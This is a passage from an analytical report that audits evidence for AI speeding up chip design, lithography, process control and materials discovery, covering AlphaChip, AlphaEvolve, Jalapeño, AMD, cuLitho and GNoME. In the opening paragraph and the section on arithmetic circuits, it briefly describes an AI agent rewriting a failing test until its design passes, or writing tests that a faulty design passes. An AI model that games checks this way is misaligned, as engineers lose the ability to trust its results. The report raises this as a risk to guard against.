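Checks also vary in how much they establish. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) discusses how engineers should decide whether to accept AI's changes to hardware. Wang points out that a passing simulation covers only the cases that someone ran. A formal proof holds only under its stated assumptions, and it can't show that the engineers specified the right behaviour. Neither check shows that signals will arrive on time in the finished layout. Wang considers it especially dangerous when an agent rewrites a failing test until its design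 passes, and argues that the system proposing a change should have no control over the criteria for accepting it.

### How AlphaChip places components

AlphaChip, a Google system, decides where the largest components of a circuit go. Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie introduced the method in the 2021 *Nature* paper *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. It works on one block of a chip at a time. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny components that each do a simple piece of logic. Placing the macros well can take engineers weeks or months because they have to evaluate each attempt with slow software.

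AlphaChip lays a grid over the block and places the macros on it one at a time, starting with the largest. At each step, a neural network takes in the netlist and the positions chosen so far, and assigns a probability to every grid cell where the next macro could go. Once all the macros are placed, a conventional program spreads groups of standard cells around them, and the system scores the layout. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network so that choices that led to good scores become more likely. Because the system scores only finished layouts, the network needs a great many attempts to learn which early choices were good.

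The system tries to make this cost as low as possible:

cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion measures how many wires must share the same space, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights λ and γ set how much each counts relative to wire length. To estimate a wire's length, the system draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the points the wire connects, then adds its width and height. If a wire joins points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Shorter wires generally carry signals faster and use less power.

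A computer can calculate this proxy cost quickly, but engineers care about the power, performance and area (PPA) of the finished chip. A layout can score well on the proxy and still have worse PPA after the wires are added.

Google also trains the network on earlier blocks before giving it a new one. This pre-training is the method's main attraction, because conventional search starts from nothing each time. Pre-training also became the main subject of the dispute.

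The *Nature* paper reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on all key measures, including power, performance and area. The comparison used five blocks of a TPU (tensor processing unit), Google's own AI chip, and also included layouts from RePlAce, an academic placement program. The TPU blocks are trade secrets, so nobody outside Google could repeat the experiment.

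### The dispute over AlphaChip

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, therefore tested the method on circuits that other researchers could obtain. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they used Google's released code and rebuilt parts that Google had published only in compiled form. They compared the results with layouts from human designers, a commercial Cadence tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s.

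Simulated annealing makes small random changes to a layout and scores each result, with lower scores being better. It keeps every change that lowers the score and sometimes keeps one that raises it, so that it doesn't get stuck in the first decent arrangement it finds. The probability of keeping a change that raises the score is e^(−increase/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. A change that raises the score by 1 has a 37% chance of being kept when T is 1, but only a 2% chance when T has fallen to 0.25.

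Simulated annealing usually scored better than reinforcement learning on Google's own cost function. The Cadence tool usually gave shorter wires in the finished layout. Cheng and colleagues also found that the cost function was a poor guide to the quality of finished layouts, which weakens any claim based on it. In 2023, Kahng retracted the favourable commentary he had written for *Nature* when the original paper came out.

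In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), the chip-design researcher Igor Markov combined these tests with an unpublished study by other Google researchers. He concluded that the method did worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and was slower. He also argued that the *Nature* paper left out steps and data needed to reproduce it, and that errors in its reporting undermined it. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023 while it investigated. In 2024 it removed the warning, let the paper stand and published an addendum.

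Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). Their main objection was that Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training, which gives the method the experience it is designed to learn from. They added that Cheng's group had used a twentieth as many processes to collect training attempts and half as many graphics processors, had stopped training too early, and had tested the method on circuits that were designed for older manufacturing processes and don't resemble modern chips.

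The objection about pre-training is strong, but the San Diego group had a reasonable excuse for not pre-training. Google had not released a pre-trained model at the time, and its documentation described results without pre-training as comparable or better on one public circuit. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, the group repeated its tests with a stronger form of simulated annealing, and reinforcement learning still did not perform best.

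People on both sides of the AlphaChip dispute have something to gain. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells conventional design software, when he published his critique. Goldie and Mirhoseini invented AlphaChip and have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that aims to automate chip design.

Google's best evidence is that it keeps using the system. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024), Google DeepMind gave figures for three versions of the TPU:

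| TPU version | Blocks laid out by AlphaChip | Average wire length compared with engineers' layouts |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 10 | −3.2% |
| v5p | 15 | −4.5% |
| Trillium | 25 | −6.2% |

Google has since reported using AlphaChip for Ironwood, the generation after Trillium. The chip-maker MediaTek has also adapted the method for its own products. Engineers with a deadline would probably not keep using a tool that produced clearly worse layouts, so this is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful.

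Still, the figures are less informative than they look. Google didn't publish the total number of blocks in each chip, so outsiders can't calculate what fraction AlphaChip laid out. The v5p is also bigger and more powerful than the v5e, which could explain some of the increase from 10 blocks to 15. If engineers used AlphaChip's layout only where it beat their own, the average wire length covers only its successes. Google also compared AlphaChip with its own engineers, while critics had asked how it compared with simulated annealing and commercial software.

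The critics' tests show that reinforcement learning without pre-training has no clear advantage over an old search method on public circuits, but they can't show how Google's full version performs on TPU blocks. Google could settle most of the dispute by having an outside laboratory run AlphaChip, simulated annealing and a commercial tool on the same TPU blocks, with equal time and computing power. AlphaChip is a real case of AI helping to design AI chips that shipped, but its advantage over conventional software is unknown without such a test.

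### Language models and arithmetic circuits

Placement software works on a circuit that engineers have already described in code, but language models can change the code itself. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which the language model Gemini proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google gave it the code for an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, and AlphaEvolve found and removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming TPU.

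The answer to the last audit question weakens this case, because AlphaEvolve's change made little or no difference to the hardware. Google DeepMind's own technical report notes that conventional synthesis software, which runs later in the design process, independently caught the same improvement, so the finished chip would have had much the same circuit without AlphaEvolve. The change did give engineers earlier feedback, and it showed that a language model could find an improvement of this sort.

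OpenAI reports larger gains from the design of Jalapeño, its first chip, which is for inference (running a trained model to answer users' requests). According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's technical account, OpenAI's engineers used the language model GPT-4o from early 2025 to look for savings in two parts of the chip. These were the vector unit, which handles lists of numbers, and the matrix unit, which handles the large multiplications that language models rely on.

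One redesigned multiplier used about 15% less standard-cell area after synthesis and produced its answer in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder also used about 15% less area, with no change in timing. OpenAI estimates that the models' suggestions, together with other changes, reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. These percentages don't apply to the whole chip, which also needs memory and external connections.

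OpenAI measured the improvements itself, against the same circuits before the models changed them. 凤凰网 reports that tests of the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. Those tests can show that the new circuits work, which matters because a multiplier that produces its result one clock cycle earlier can cause errors in the circuits around it. But they can't directly confirm a saving of 13%, because OpenAI never manufactured a Jalapeño with the old circuits. That figure comes from comparing two designs in software. Engineers routinely rely on such comparisons, so there is no particular reason to doubt it, though some of a saving measured at synthesis can disappear during layout.

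According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, OpenAI's president said that the company's approach to components people had already optimised was to "just pour compute into it". He said human designers would have needed weeks to find the same improvements, so OpenAI's engineers could probably have made them with more time. The models' help still matters on a project with a fixed deadline, because engineers never have time for everything they want to do. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) similarly credits AI's work on these circuits with fitting more computing performance into the chip on schedule.

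Language models had their first successes with arithmetic circuits because a multiplier has an exact definition, so software can check whether a new version still gives the right answers, and synthesis quickly shows how much area it needs. A model can therefore try many versions without taking up much of an engineer's time. Much of chip design has less exact requirements. Wang's example is the instruction to "preserve throughput", which could mean one transfer on every clock cycle or just a good average when traffic comes in bursts. A model could implement the wrong meaning and then write tests that the faulty design passes.

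### How much of Jalapeño's performance came from AI?

Jalapeño is a fast chip. On three public language models, OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. The comparison uses each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, although it never drew more than 550 watts for long in these tests. SemiAnalysis, the chip research company that created the benchmark, ran it with OpenAI's engineers in OpenAI's laboratory. This gives outside support for the chip's speed, though a test in a customer's data centre would be more independent.

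We can learn little from the benchmark about how much AI contributed to the design. Even if AI had cut the entire chip's power use by 13%, a very generous assumption, work per watt would have risen by only about 15% (1/0.87). The reported lead is 50% to 90%, so most of it must come from something else. OpenAI gives much of the credit to designing the chip, memory, network and software together so that data moves around less. SemiAnalysis also mentions the chip's HBM4 memory, which is a newer type than the memory in the Nvidia systems.

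AI may have contributed to those choices too. OpenAI says its models help engineers explore designs and test them on real workloads, but it gives no figures. The models also write programs for the finished chip, but that gain doesn't depend on who designed the hardware.

### Nine months or sixteen?

The most widely repeated claim about Jalapeño is that it was developed quickly. OpenAI (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil LLM-optimized inference chip* that the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which OpenAI believes is the fastest development cycle ever for a high-performance chip of this kind. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* notes that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is normally considered fast. Roach (2026) accordingly reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI cut typical timelines in half.

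But an initial design comes later than a concept. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the start of design work to mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Jon Peddie Research also gives roughly 16 months and calls that unusually fast for a company's first chip. This would put tape-out in about November 2025 and the start of OpenAI's nine months around February 2025, after some seven months of hiring and early work.

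The speed-up depends heavily on which period one counts:

| Period | Length | Speed-up against 18 months | Speed-up against 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial design to tape-out | 9 months | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| First hiring to tape-out | 16 months | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The longer period is closer to the usual meaning of "concept to tape-out", though it may be slightly unfair to OpenAI, since an established company wouldn't have had to hire a team first. By that measure, Jalapeño was at least a little faster than a project the industry already considers fast, and at most 1.5 times as fast. The project would take about two and a half years if counted from mid-2024 to the end of 2026, when OpenAI plans to start using the chips in its data centres.

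Wang gives a more general reason to distrust such figures. A speedup in hardware design is undefined unless the projects being compared have similar products, complexity, staffing, technology and acceptance standards, which they almost never do. A large team designing a simple chip with few checks will finish sooner than a small team designing a complex chip with thorough checks, whatever tools the engineers use. The normal schedule is also hard to establish, because 75% of chip projects ran late in a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites. A new project will look faster when compared with the time other projects took than with the time they had planned.

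Wang also distinguishes three "clocks" in hardware projects: the time it takes to produce a candidate design, the time to establish that the design is acceptable, and the time to make or test something physical. AI has sped up the first clock most. If it produces more candidates than engineers and their software can check, the number of accepted changes may even fall. Synopsys has reported up to a 50-fold acceleration in producing validated circuit code in one selected workflow, and Cadence has reported productivity gains in selected early design tasks. Wang argues that comparing or multiplying these numbers makes no sense, because the companies measured different tasks against different baselines. Wang would instead measure the time from requesting a change to accepting it, with all the original requirements still in force.

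Even a well-defined speed-up for Jalapeño wouldn't be due to AI alone. OpenAI attributes the pace to three things: close collaboration between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise in silicon implementation, and the use of its models to accelerate "parts of" the design and optimisation. Silicon implementation generally means turning circuit code into a layout that a factory can make. It is a large and risky part of the job, and Broadcom, which handled it, has helped Google develop TPUs for years. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom added specific knowledge. SemiAnalysis sees the chip as proof that AI accelerates chip design, but in the same passage it also credits a lot of money, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team.

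Without AI, a well-funded team with Broadcom's help might have finished in ten months or in fifteen. No published evidence distinguishes between these possibilities, so the nine-month figure can't be used to estimate how much AI speeds up chip design.

### OpenAI's work for AMD

OpenAI's work for AMD avoids some of these problems because AMD's designs existed before the models worked on them. OpenAI published the results in November 2026 in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. According to 凤凰网, the models rewrote circuit code that AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily, for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor, and improved power, performance and area (PPA) by up to 14%. OpenAI says the work took less than five months and would normally have taken about a year. AMD also tested the models' changes to blocks of its next flagship CPU, where the improvements were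 below 10%.

This is a better baseline than Jalapeño's. A company designing its first chip may leave easy savings in its circuits, but AMD has been designing processors for decades. The result also suggests that the method works outside the company that developed it.

"Up to 14%" describes the best result, so typical blocks improved by less. A single PPA percentage can also make modest changes look larger. For example, if a score multiplies power by area and divides by speed, a block that uses 5% less power and 5% less area and runs 5% faster scores 14% better (0.95 × 0.95 / 1.05 = 0.86). The comparison with a year of ordinary work is an estimate, because no second team spent a year on the same blocks. The easiest improvements from a new tool may also come first, in which case the next five months would bring less.

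AMD is in a good position to check the changes, and it has accepted some of them into a design it recently sent for manufacture. Others are in its production files for later versions. A company doesn't risk an expensive set of masks on changes it distrusts, so AMD's acceptance of them is stronger evidence than a press release. But AMD isn't a neutral judge, because it sells chips to OpenAI and in 2025 granted OpenAI warrants to buy up to about a tenth of its shares. Neither company has published measurements from manufactured chips. The chips still need three to four months in the factory, so the first measurements could hardly arrive before early 2027.

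### Whole processors designed by agents

Other projects have AI do much more of the design, but their results are further from a useful product. devtake's *An AI agent built a working RISC-V CPU from a 219-word prompt*, which relays an *IEEE Spectrum* article, describes an agent from the startup Verkor that turned a 219-word list of requirements into a complete processor layout in 12 hours. The processor, VerCore, uses RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor understands. It reached 1.48 GHz on a simulated 7-nanometre manufacturing process and performed about as well as a budget Intel Celeron processor from 2010. This was apparently the first reported case of an agent going from a specification to a manufacturable file with no human help.

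AI covered more stages in VerCore than in any other case here, but VerCore is one of the least relevant to AI's own progress. Small RISC-V processors are a standard exercise with many public examples, so the agent had established designs to follow, and data centres don't need processors comparable to a 2010 Celeron. The simulated process gives a rough idea of the chip's speed but doesn't show whether a manufactured chip would work.

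OpenAI has also used its model GPT‑6 Astra to improve existing RISC-V processors and to design one from a specification. These tests help track what models can do, since other laboratories can set their own models the same tasks. Like VerCore, they aren't evidence that anyone makes better AI chips as a result.

Architect Labs' Redwood has gone one step beyond simulation and runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. This allows much longer and more realistic tests than simulation, and can show that the logic behaves correctly on the programs tested. But no factory has made Redwood, and an FPGA imitates its circuits with generic parts that are slower and larger than dedicated ones, so these tests don't establish the speed, power use or area a manufactured Redwood would have.

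### Is AI doing a growing share of design work?

The four cases that involve parts of commercial chips compare as follows:

| Case | Stage | Baseline | Independent check | Silicon status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip (from 2021) | Placing macros | Layouts by Google's engineers | Outsiders found no advantage on public circuits; none has tested TPU blocks | In several TPU generations |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Code for one arithmetic circuit | Google's existing circuit | None outside Google | Included in an upcoming TPU when announced |
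| Jalapeño (2026) | Code for arithmetic circuits | The same circuits before AI's changes | None for the area savings; SemiAnalysis tested the whole chip | Working samples; data-centre use planned for late 2026 |
| AMD (2026) | Code for processor blocks | AMD's optimised blocks | AMD, a business partner | Some changes sent for manufacture; no measurements published |

AI works on more of the design process than it did in 2021. It has moved from placing components to rewriting circuits, and its use has spread from one company's chips to another's. The gains in circuit code have also become more substantial. The notable example in 2025 was a change that conventional software would have made anyway, but a year later AMD was accepting changes to blocks that its own engineers had optimised.

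We can't tell from these four cases whether AI does a larger share of the work, because none of them reports the total amount of work. A gain in PPA doesn't measure that share. AI might shrink a unit by 10% by redesigning a few multipliers that took up 2% of the engineers' time, which would be only 2% of the work. Writing half of the tests for the same chip would be far more of the work, but wouldn't shrink the chip at all. None of the cases gives a figure for AI's contribution to verification, which is the largest job.

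The cases also reached the public because they went well. Companies have little reason to announce that their engineers tried a model and went back to their old software. AlphaChip's block counts are the only repeated measurement among the cases, and they don't include the total number of blocks. The sequence of cases and the surge in design agents since 2024 make it plausible that AI is automating a growing share of hardware research, but they don't provide an estimate of that share, which is needed to test the condition for explosive growth.

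Better evidence would not be hard to collect. OpenAI is well into developing a second generation of Jalapeño and has started on a third. If it recorded engineers' hours, spending on AI and accepted changes at each stage, comparing the three generations would show whether AI's share of the work is growing. AMD could run an even better test. It could randomly assign half the blocks in its next chip to work with OpenAI's models, give the other half to engineers with conventional software and the same budget, and compare the results after the same number of weeks.

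## Auditing the cases in chip manufacturing and materials

AI also helps to run the factories that make chips and to search for the materials they use. A new process or material can improve more chips than a better circuit can, because it can apply to every chip that a factory makes. The same audit questions apply, but factories have started to run their software on graphics processors (GPUs), the same chips that run AI, so company announcements often present the gains from a faster computer as an advance made by AI.

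### Calculating the shape of a mask

A factory prints a circuit by shining light through or off a mask. The details are so small that light spreads out at their edges, so a mask shaped exactly like the circuit would print shortened lines, rounded corners and wires that touch. Computational lithography calculates a distorted mask that prints the intended circuit.

Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, describe the usual method. Software divides the edges of the mask's shapes into short segments, then repeats four steps:

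1. Simulate what the current mask would print.
2. Measure how far each printed edge is from its intended position.
3. Propose moving the segments to reduce these errors.
4. Reject any move that would make the mask impossible to manufacture.

Working out the mask patterns for a modern chip is the largest computing job in chip manufacturing because the chip has trillions of shapes. Nvidia (2024) estimates that one set of masks can take 30 million or more hours of processor time.

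Nvidia sells a software library called cuLitho that moves this work from conventional processors (CPUs) to GPUs. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who work at Nvidia and the Belgian research centre IMEC, tested it on 25 layouts for IMEC's 3-nanometre process. With GPUs and rewritten algorithms, the job ran 34 times as fast as on CPUs. They then added a neural network that predicts the finished mask, so that the software starts close to the answer and needs half as many rounds of correction. This multiplied the speed by a further 1.7, to 57 times the CPU speed.

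Suppose the calculation takes two weeks on CPUs. GPUs cut it to about ten hours, and AI cuts that to just under six. AI has saved about four hours in a project that then spends three to four months in the factory. If engineers had instead added the network to the CPU software first and got the same 1.7-fold speedup, it would have saved almost six days. The 1.7-fold speedup is the fairer measure of AI's contribution because, unlike the hours saved, it doesn't depend on which improvement came first.

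That gain looks solid. The network supplies only a starting point and conventional physics software finishes the mask, so a bad prediction wastes time but shouldn't produce a faulty chip. The AI-assisted masks were as accurate as those made without AI. The comparison leaves out the time needed to train the network, but a factory can reuse the trained network for later chips with the same process and type of layout.

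IMEC also printed real wafers, using masks designed to tolerate small focusing errors in the printing machine. The correction needed to make such masks is too slow to be practical on CPUs. The range of focus over which the pattern printed properly grew by 35%, and errors in line width fell by 19%. GPUs without AI ran this correction 14 times as fast as CPUs ran a simpler one, so faster computing made these valuable improvements practical, and AI only sped up the process further.

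### From a 57-fold speed-up to 20%

The gain is much smaller in production. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that their 57-fold speed-up reduces the computing cost of each chip layer only 5.7-fold, because GPU systems are expensive. TSMC began moving cuLitho into production in 2024, after tests in which GPUs sped up some workflows nearly 60-fold. Nvidia (2026) reported that cuLitho had improved TSMC's "cost effectiveness or cycle time" by 20–50% compared with CPUs.

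Nvidia doesn't explain the difference. TSMC may be timing a longer workflow, or it may have spent the extra computing power on more careful masks. Nvidia also gives no separate figure for AI's part in the production gain. A forecaster who took the 57-fold figure as the improvement in chip-making would overstate that improvement dozens of times over and credit AI with work that GPUs did.

Headlines make it easy to credit AI with speed-ups that have other sources. 이 (2026), in *[세미콘 웨스트 2026]엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속*, reports that Siemens has combined its Calibre software with cuLitho and runs lithography calculations up to 12 times as fast. The "AI" in the headline refers to the chips to be made, and the speed-up comes from cuLitho, a GPU library.

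The GPU gains are part of the old loop in which computers help make computers, with AI developers now the main customers. They aren't evidence that AI does more of the research.

The startup Substrate is a cleaner case of AI's own contribution because its speedup came from better code. AlphaEvolve, a system that rewrites programs with a language model, sped up Substrate's lithography simulations "multi-fold", according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). But Google DeepMind doesn't give an exact figure or describe how good the original code was. A young company's program probably has more room for improvement than commercial software that engineers have tuned for two decades.

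Substrate's faster simulations also can't add to the supply of AI chips until a factory uses the machine it is developing, though they may help the company finish that machine sooner. Substrate wants to replace ASML's machines with ones that print using X-rays from a particle accelerator. Bloomberg's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) said the company "faces long odds", and heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* noted that it had published few technical details and no concrete timeline.

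### People first, algorithms last

After printing marks out a pattern, the factory carves it into the wafer, often by plasma etching, in which an electrically charged gas removes material. Engineers control an etch through a recipe of settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature. There can be trillions of combinations, and each test on a real wafer costs more than a thousand dollars, so engineers typically try only about a hundred.

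Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, turned this search into a game. They work at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, and they built a simulator of etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Players had to find a recipe that met every target at the lowest cost. Testing cost $1,000 per recipe, plus $1,000 per batch. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success.

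Six process engineers with doctorates played, three of whom had more than seven years' experience. They competed against three algorithms that used Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far, picks the most promising recipe to test next and then updates the model. The algorithms started with no information about plasma physics.

| Player | Cost of reaching the target |
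|---|---|
| Best engineer | $105,000 |
| Algorithm alone, in the one run allowed to continue past $105,000 | $739,000 |
| Best engineer followed by best algorithm | $52,000 (median of 100 runs) |

On their own, the algorithms beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. They wasted tests on hopeless regions that an engineer would have avoided. The engineers made quick progress at first but then struggled to meet all the targets at once, a stage at which the algorithms did well. The timing of the handover from engineer to algorithm mattered a good deal. An engineer who stopped too early left the algorithm too little to work with, and one who stopped too late had already spent most of the money.

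The baseline is strong, since the algorithm had to improve on the best of six professionals. But besides supplying early data, the engineer narrowed the range of settings that the algorithm could search, which by itself made a random recipe about 90 times as likely to succeed. Kanarik and colleagues also found the best handover point by trying five, which a factory can't do with real wafers. Real machines also drift and produce noisy measurements, unlike the simulated ones.

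Halving the cost may not halve the time, either. The engineers tested about four recipes per batch, so $105,000 pays for roughly 21 batches. The algorithm tested one recipe per batch, so 21 of its batches would cost only $42,000. The cheaper method may therefore have needed about as many rounds of experiments as the engineer did. The number of rounds probably matters more to a feedback loop than the cost. The savings are tiny next to the billions that a new factory costs, while a delay in one step can hold up a whole process.

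Later researchers have used deep learning for related tasks. *EPreNet*, a 2026 paper on predicting etched shapes, sorts this work into three kinds: tuning the settings, monitoring machines for drift, and predicting the result of an etch before running it. One of the networks it describes predicts a type of etching error in flat patterns to within 15% on average. That could help an engineer rule out bad recipes early, but fine-tuning a recipe needs much more accuracy. Most of the models also handle only a few key parameters.

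The algorithms may not always need a human expert at the start. Kanarik and colleagues suggested giving them some of the engineers' knowledge, and a language model of late 2026 has already been trained on much of the published research on plasma. Having one play the same game would be a cheap test of whether it can replace the engineer in the early stage.

### What better process control is worth

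Once a recipe works, the factory has to repeat it on thousands of wafers. According to Nvidia, TSMC condenses hundreds of thousands of measurements from thousands of steps into inputs for machine-learning models, which have reduced the variation between wafers. TSMC also uses image recognition to find nanometre-sized defects and spends less time relabelling examples when a process changes.

Nvidia calls the reduction in variation "significant" but attaches no number to it, and it gives no figures for yield, the share of finished chips that work. Yield is what determines how many more AI chips such improvements produce. A simple model, which assumes that defects fall at random and that any defect ruins a chip, shows how to convert one into the other:

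yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit area)

Suppose a factory's wafers have 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A large AI chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 45%. If AI helps remove a tenth of the defects, the yield rises to 49%, and each wafer gives about 8% more working chips. For a phone component of 1 square centimetre, the same improvement gives only 1% more. Process control is therefore worth more to AI than to most other users of chips. The real gain would be smaller than 8%, because designers include spare circuits that let them sell chips with a few defects.

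High-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply, is even more sensitive to yield because manufacturers stack the chips. If each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 98% chance of working, the whole stack works 78% of the time. At 99% per layer, it works 89% of the time, so the same factory would produce 13% more memory. Memory-makers also etch deep, narrow holes like the one in Lam's game, so better etching could help them directly. But the most prominent figure from a memory-maker again concerns computing speed. In 2025, Samsung and Nvidia reported that GPUs sped up computational lithography roughly 20-fold.

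An outsider can't easily fill this gap, since yields are among a chip-maker's most closely guarded secrets. Yields also rise as engineers gain experience with a process, with or without AI, so even a company with complete records would need to compare similar production lines with and without the AI system.

### How a material gets into a chip

Improving a recipe for a familiar material is faster than introducing a new material, which has to pass through five stages. These stages can take a long time, and hafnium oxide, for example, did not reach the transistors of ordinary processors until 2007.

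| Stage | Question | Hafnium oxide |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Should the compound be stable? | Already known for decades; a 1996 study screened oxides for use next to silicon |
| Synthesis | Can anyone make it? | Already routine in bulk, but transistors needed extremely thin, even films |
| Measured properties | Does it do what people want? | Holds charge about five times as well as silicon dioxide of the same thickness |
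| Process integration | Does it still work alongside everything else in the chip? | Intel announced fast transistors in 2003 |
| Volume production | Can a factory make it reliably and cheaply? | Intel began selling processors in 2007 |

A transistor has a thin insulating layer between its gate, which switches it on and off, and the silicon underneath. Engineers had made this layer of silicon dioxide since the 1960s and kept thinning it until it was about five atoms thick and leaked current. An insulator that holds more charge can do the same job in a thicker layer:

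equivalent thickness = actual thickness × 3.9 / k

Here k, the dielectric constant, measures how well the material holds charge, and 3.9 is the value for silicon dioxide. With k at 20, a 3-nanometre layer of hafnium oxide works like 0.6 nanometres of silicon dioxide but leaks far less current.

Most of the difficulty came after people knew this. Hafnium oxide worked badly with the silicon gates of the time, so Intel had to switch to metal gates, with different metals for the two types of transistor. It also needed a way to deposit the film almost one atomic layer at a time. The first products came 11 years after the 1996 study and four years after Intel announced working transistors. An AI system that discovers crystals would have saved none of this time, because hafnium oxide was already known.

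AI could have helped with the experiments. If automated laboratories had compressed the seven years to 2003 into one and changed nothing else, hafnium oxide would have reached processors in five years instead of 11. This large gain would have come from faster laboratory work and engineering, which get less publicity than lists of new crystals.

Eleven years is also fairly quick. Yang's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self Driving Labs* gives an average of 20 years from laboratory to deployment for new materials. Hafnium oxide had the advantage of an industry that urgently needed it and could pay.

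Semiconductors only a few atoms thick show how hard integration can be. Researchers in Switzerland built a transistor from a single layer of molybdenum disulphide in 2011. Fifteen years later, *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reported that IMEC, ASML and TSMC had made both types of transistor from such materials on a full-sized wafer with standard production tools, and that 94% of the devices worked. This is progress, but a processor has billions of transistors. If each transistor has an independent 94% chance of working, a circuit that needs 100 of them would work about once in 500 attempts.

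Integration is hard partly because the material and the manufacturing process constrain each other. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, a 2026 review, explains this for photoresists, the light-sensitive films that record a circuit's pattern. A resist's chemistry determines which process settings are possible, and mass production limits its viscosity, how fast its solvent evaporates and how far acid can spread through it. An AI system that optimises a resist for sensitivity alone could therefore recommend one that no factory can use. The review proposes designing the material and the process together, with intelligent systems that track drift and defects and adjust the settings. Such systems would need factory data that materials researchers seldom see.

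### Hundreds of thousands of crystals

The largest claims for AI concern the first stage. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a system that had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals, roughly eight times as many as researchers knew before. GNoME generates candidate structures and estimates the energy of each with a neural network. It then checks the best ones with a slower physics calculation and retrains the network on the results.

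A crystal counts as "stable" here if, at a temperature of absolute zero, no combination of other known compounds made from the same atoms is calculated to have lower energy. This doesn't mean that anyone can make the crystal, that it would survive a factory's furnaces, or that it would be useful. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, which supports the accuracy of the predictions but also means that AI didn't discover those 736 in any practical sense.

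Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements, and others were small variations on known materials. GNoME is therefore better evidence that AI speeds up a calculation than that it has expanded the supply of useful materials.

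A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was built to synthesize compounds. Software trained on published research proposed recipes, and robots mixed powders and heated them. Another program analyzed X-ray patterns to identify the products. When a recipe failed, the system tried another. In 2023, its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

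Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the products and concluded that none was a new material. Their objections included that the automatic X-ray analysis was unreliable and that the predictions neglected disorder. The predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials similar atoms often swap places at random, so a supposedly new ordered compound can turn out to be a known disordered one.

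A-Lab's developers defended their results but accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. Even if Leeman and colleagues are right on every point, A-Lab showed that robots can run many syntheses without a break. But it lacked a reliable check on the products, and without one, a faster laboratory also makes more mistakes in the same amount of time.

MatterGen, which Microsoft published in 2025, generates crystals likely to have a property that the user specifies. In its main experimental test, researchers asked for a material that resists compression to a given degree. They made one of its suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured a resistance about 15% below the target. The test went one stage further than A-Lab because the researchers measured a useful property. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that a disordered form of the same compound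 was reported in 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data. The experiment is therefore evidence that MatterGen can match a requested property, but it gives little evidence that MatterGen can find new materials.

Companies have since put more money into the later stages. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in 2025 to build laboratories where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Its founders are Liam Fedus, a former OpenAI researcher, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead GNoME. The company's best-known goal is a better superconductor, but it has also described a more modest project in which AI agents help a chip-maker's engineers interpret their data on a heat problem. That project could affect chips much sooner than a superconductor could, because it starts inside a customer's existing process.

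Simulation is also getting faster. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made a chemistry software company's models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast to train and to run. The company, Schrödinger, expects to screen candidate molecules in days instead of months. TSMC runs some of its chemistry simulations 50 times as fast as before, but that gain comes from GPUs.

### Why the first uses may be outside the chip

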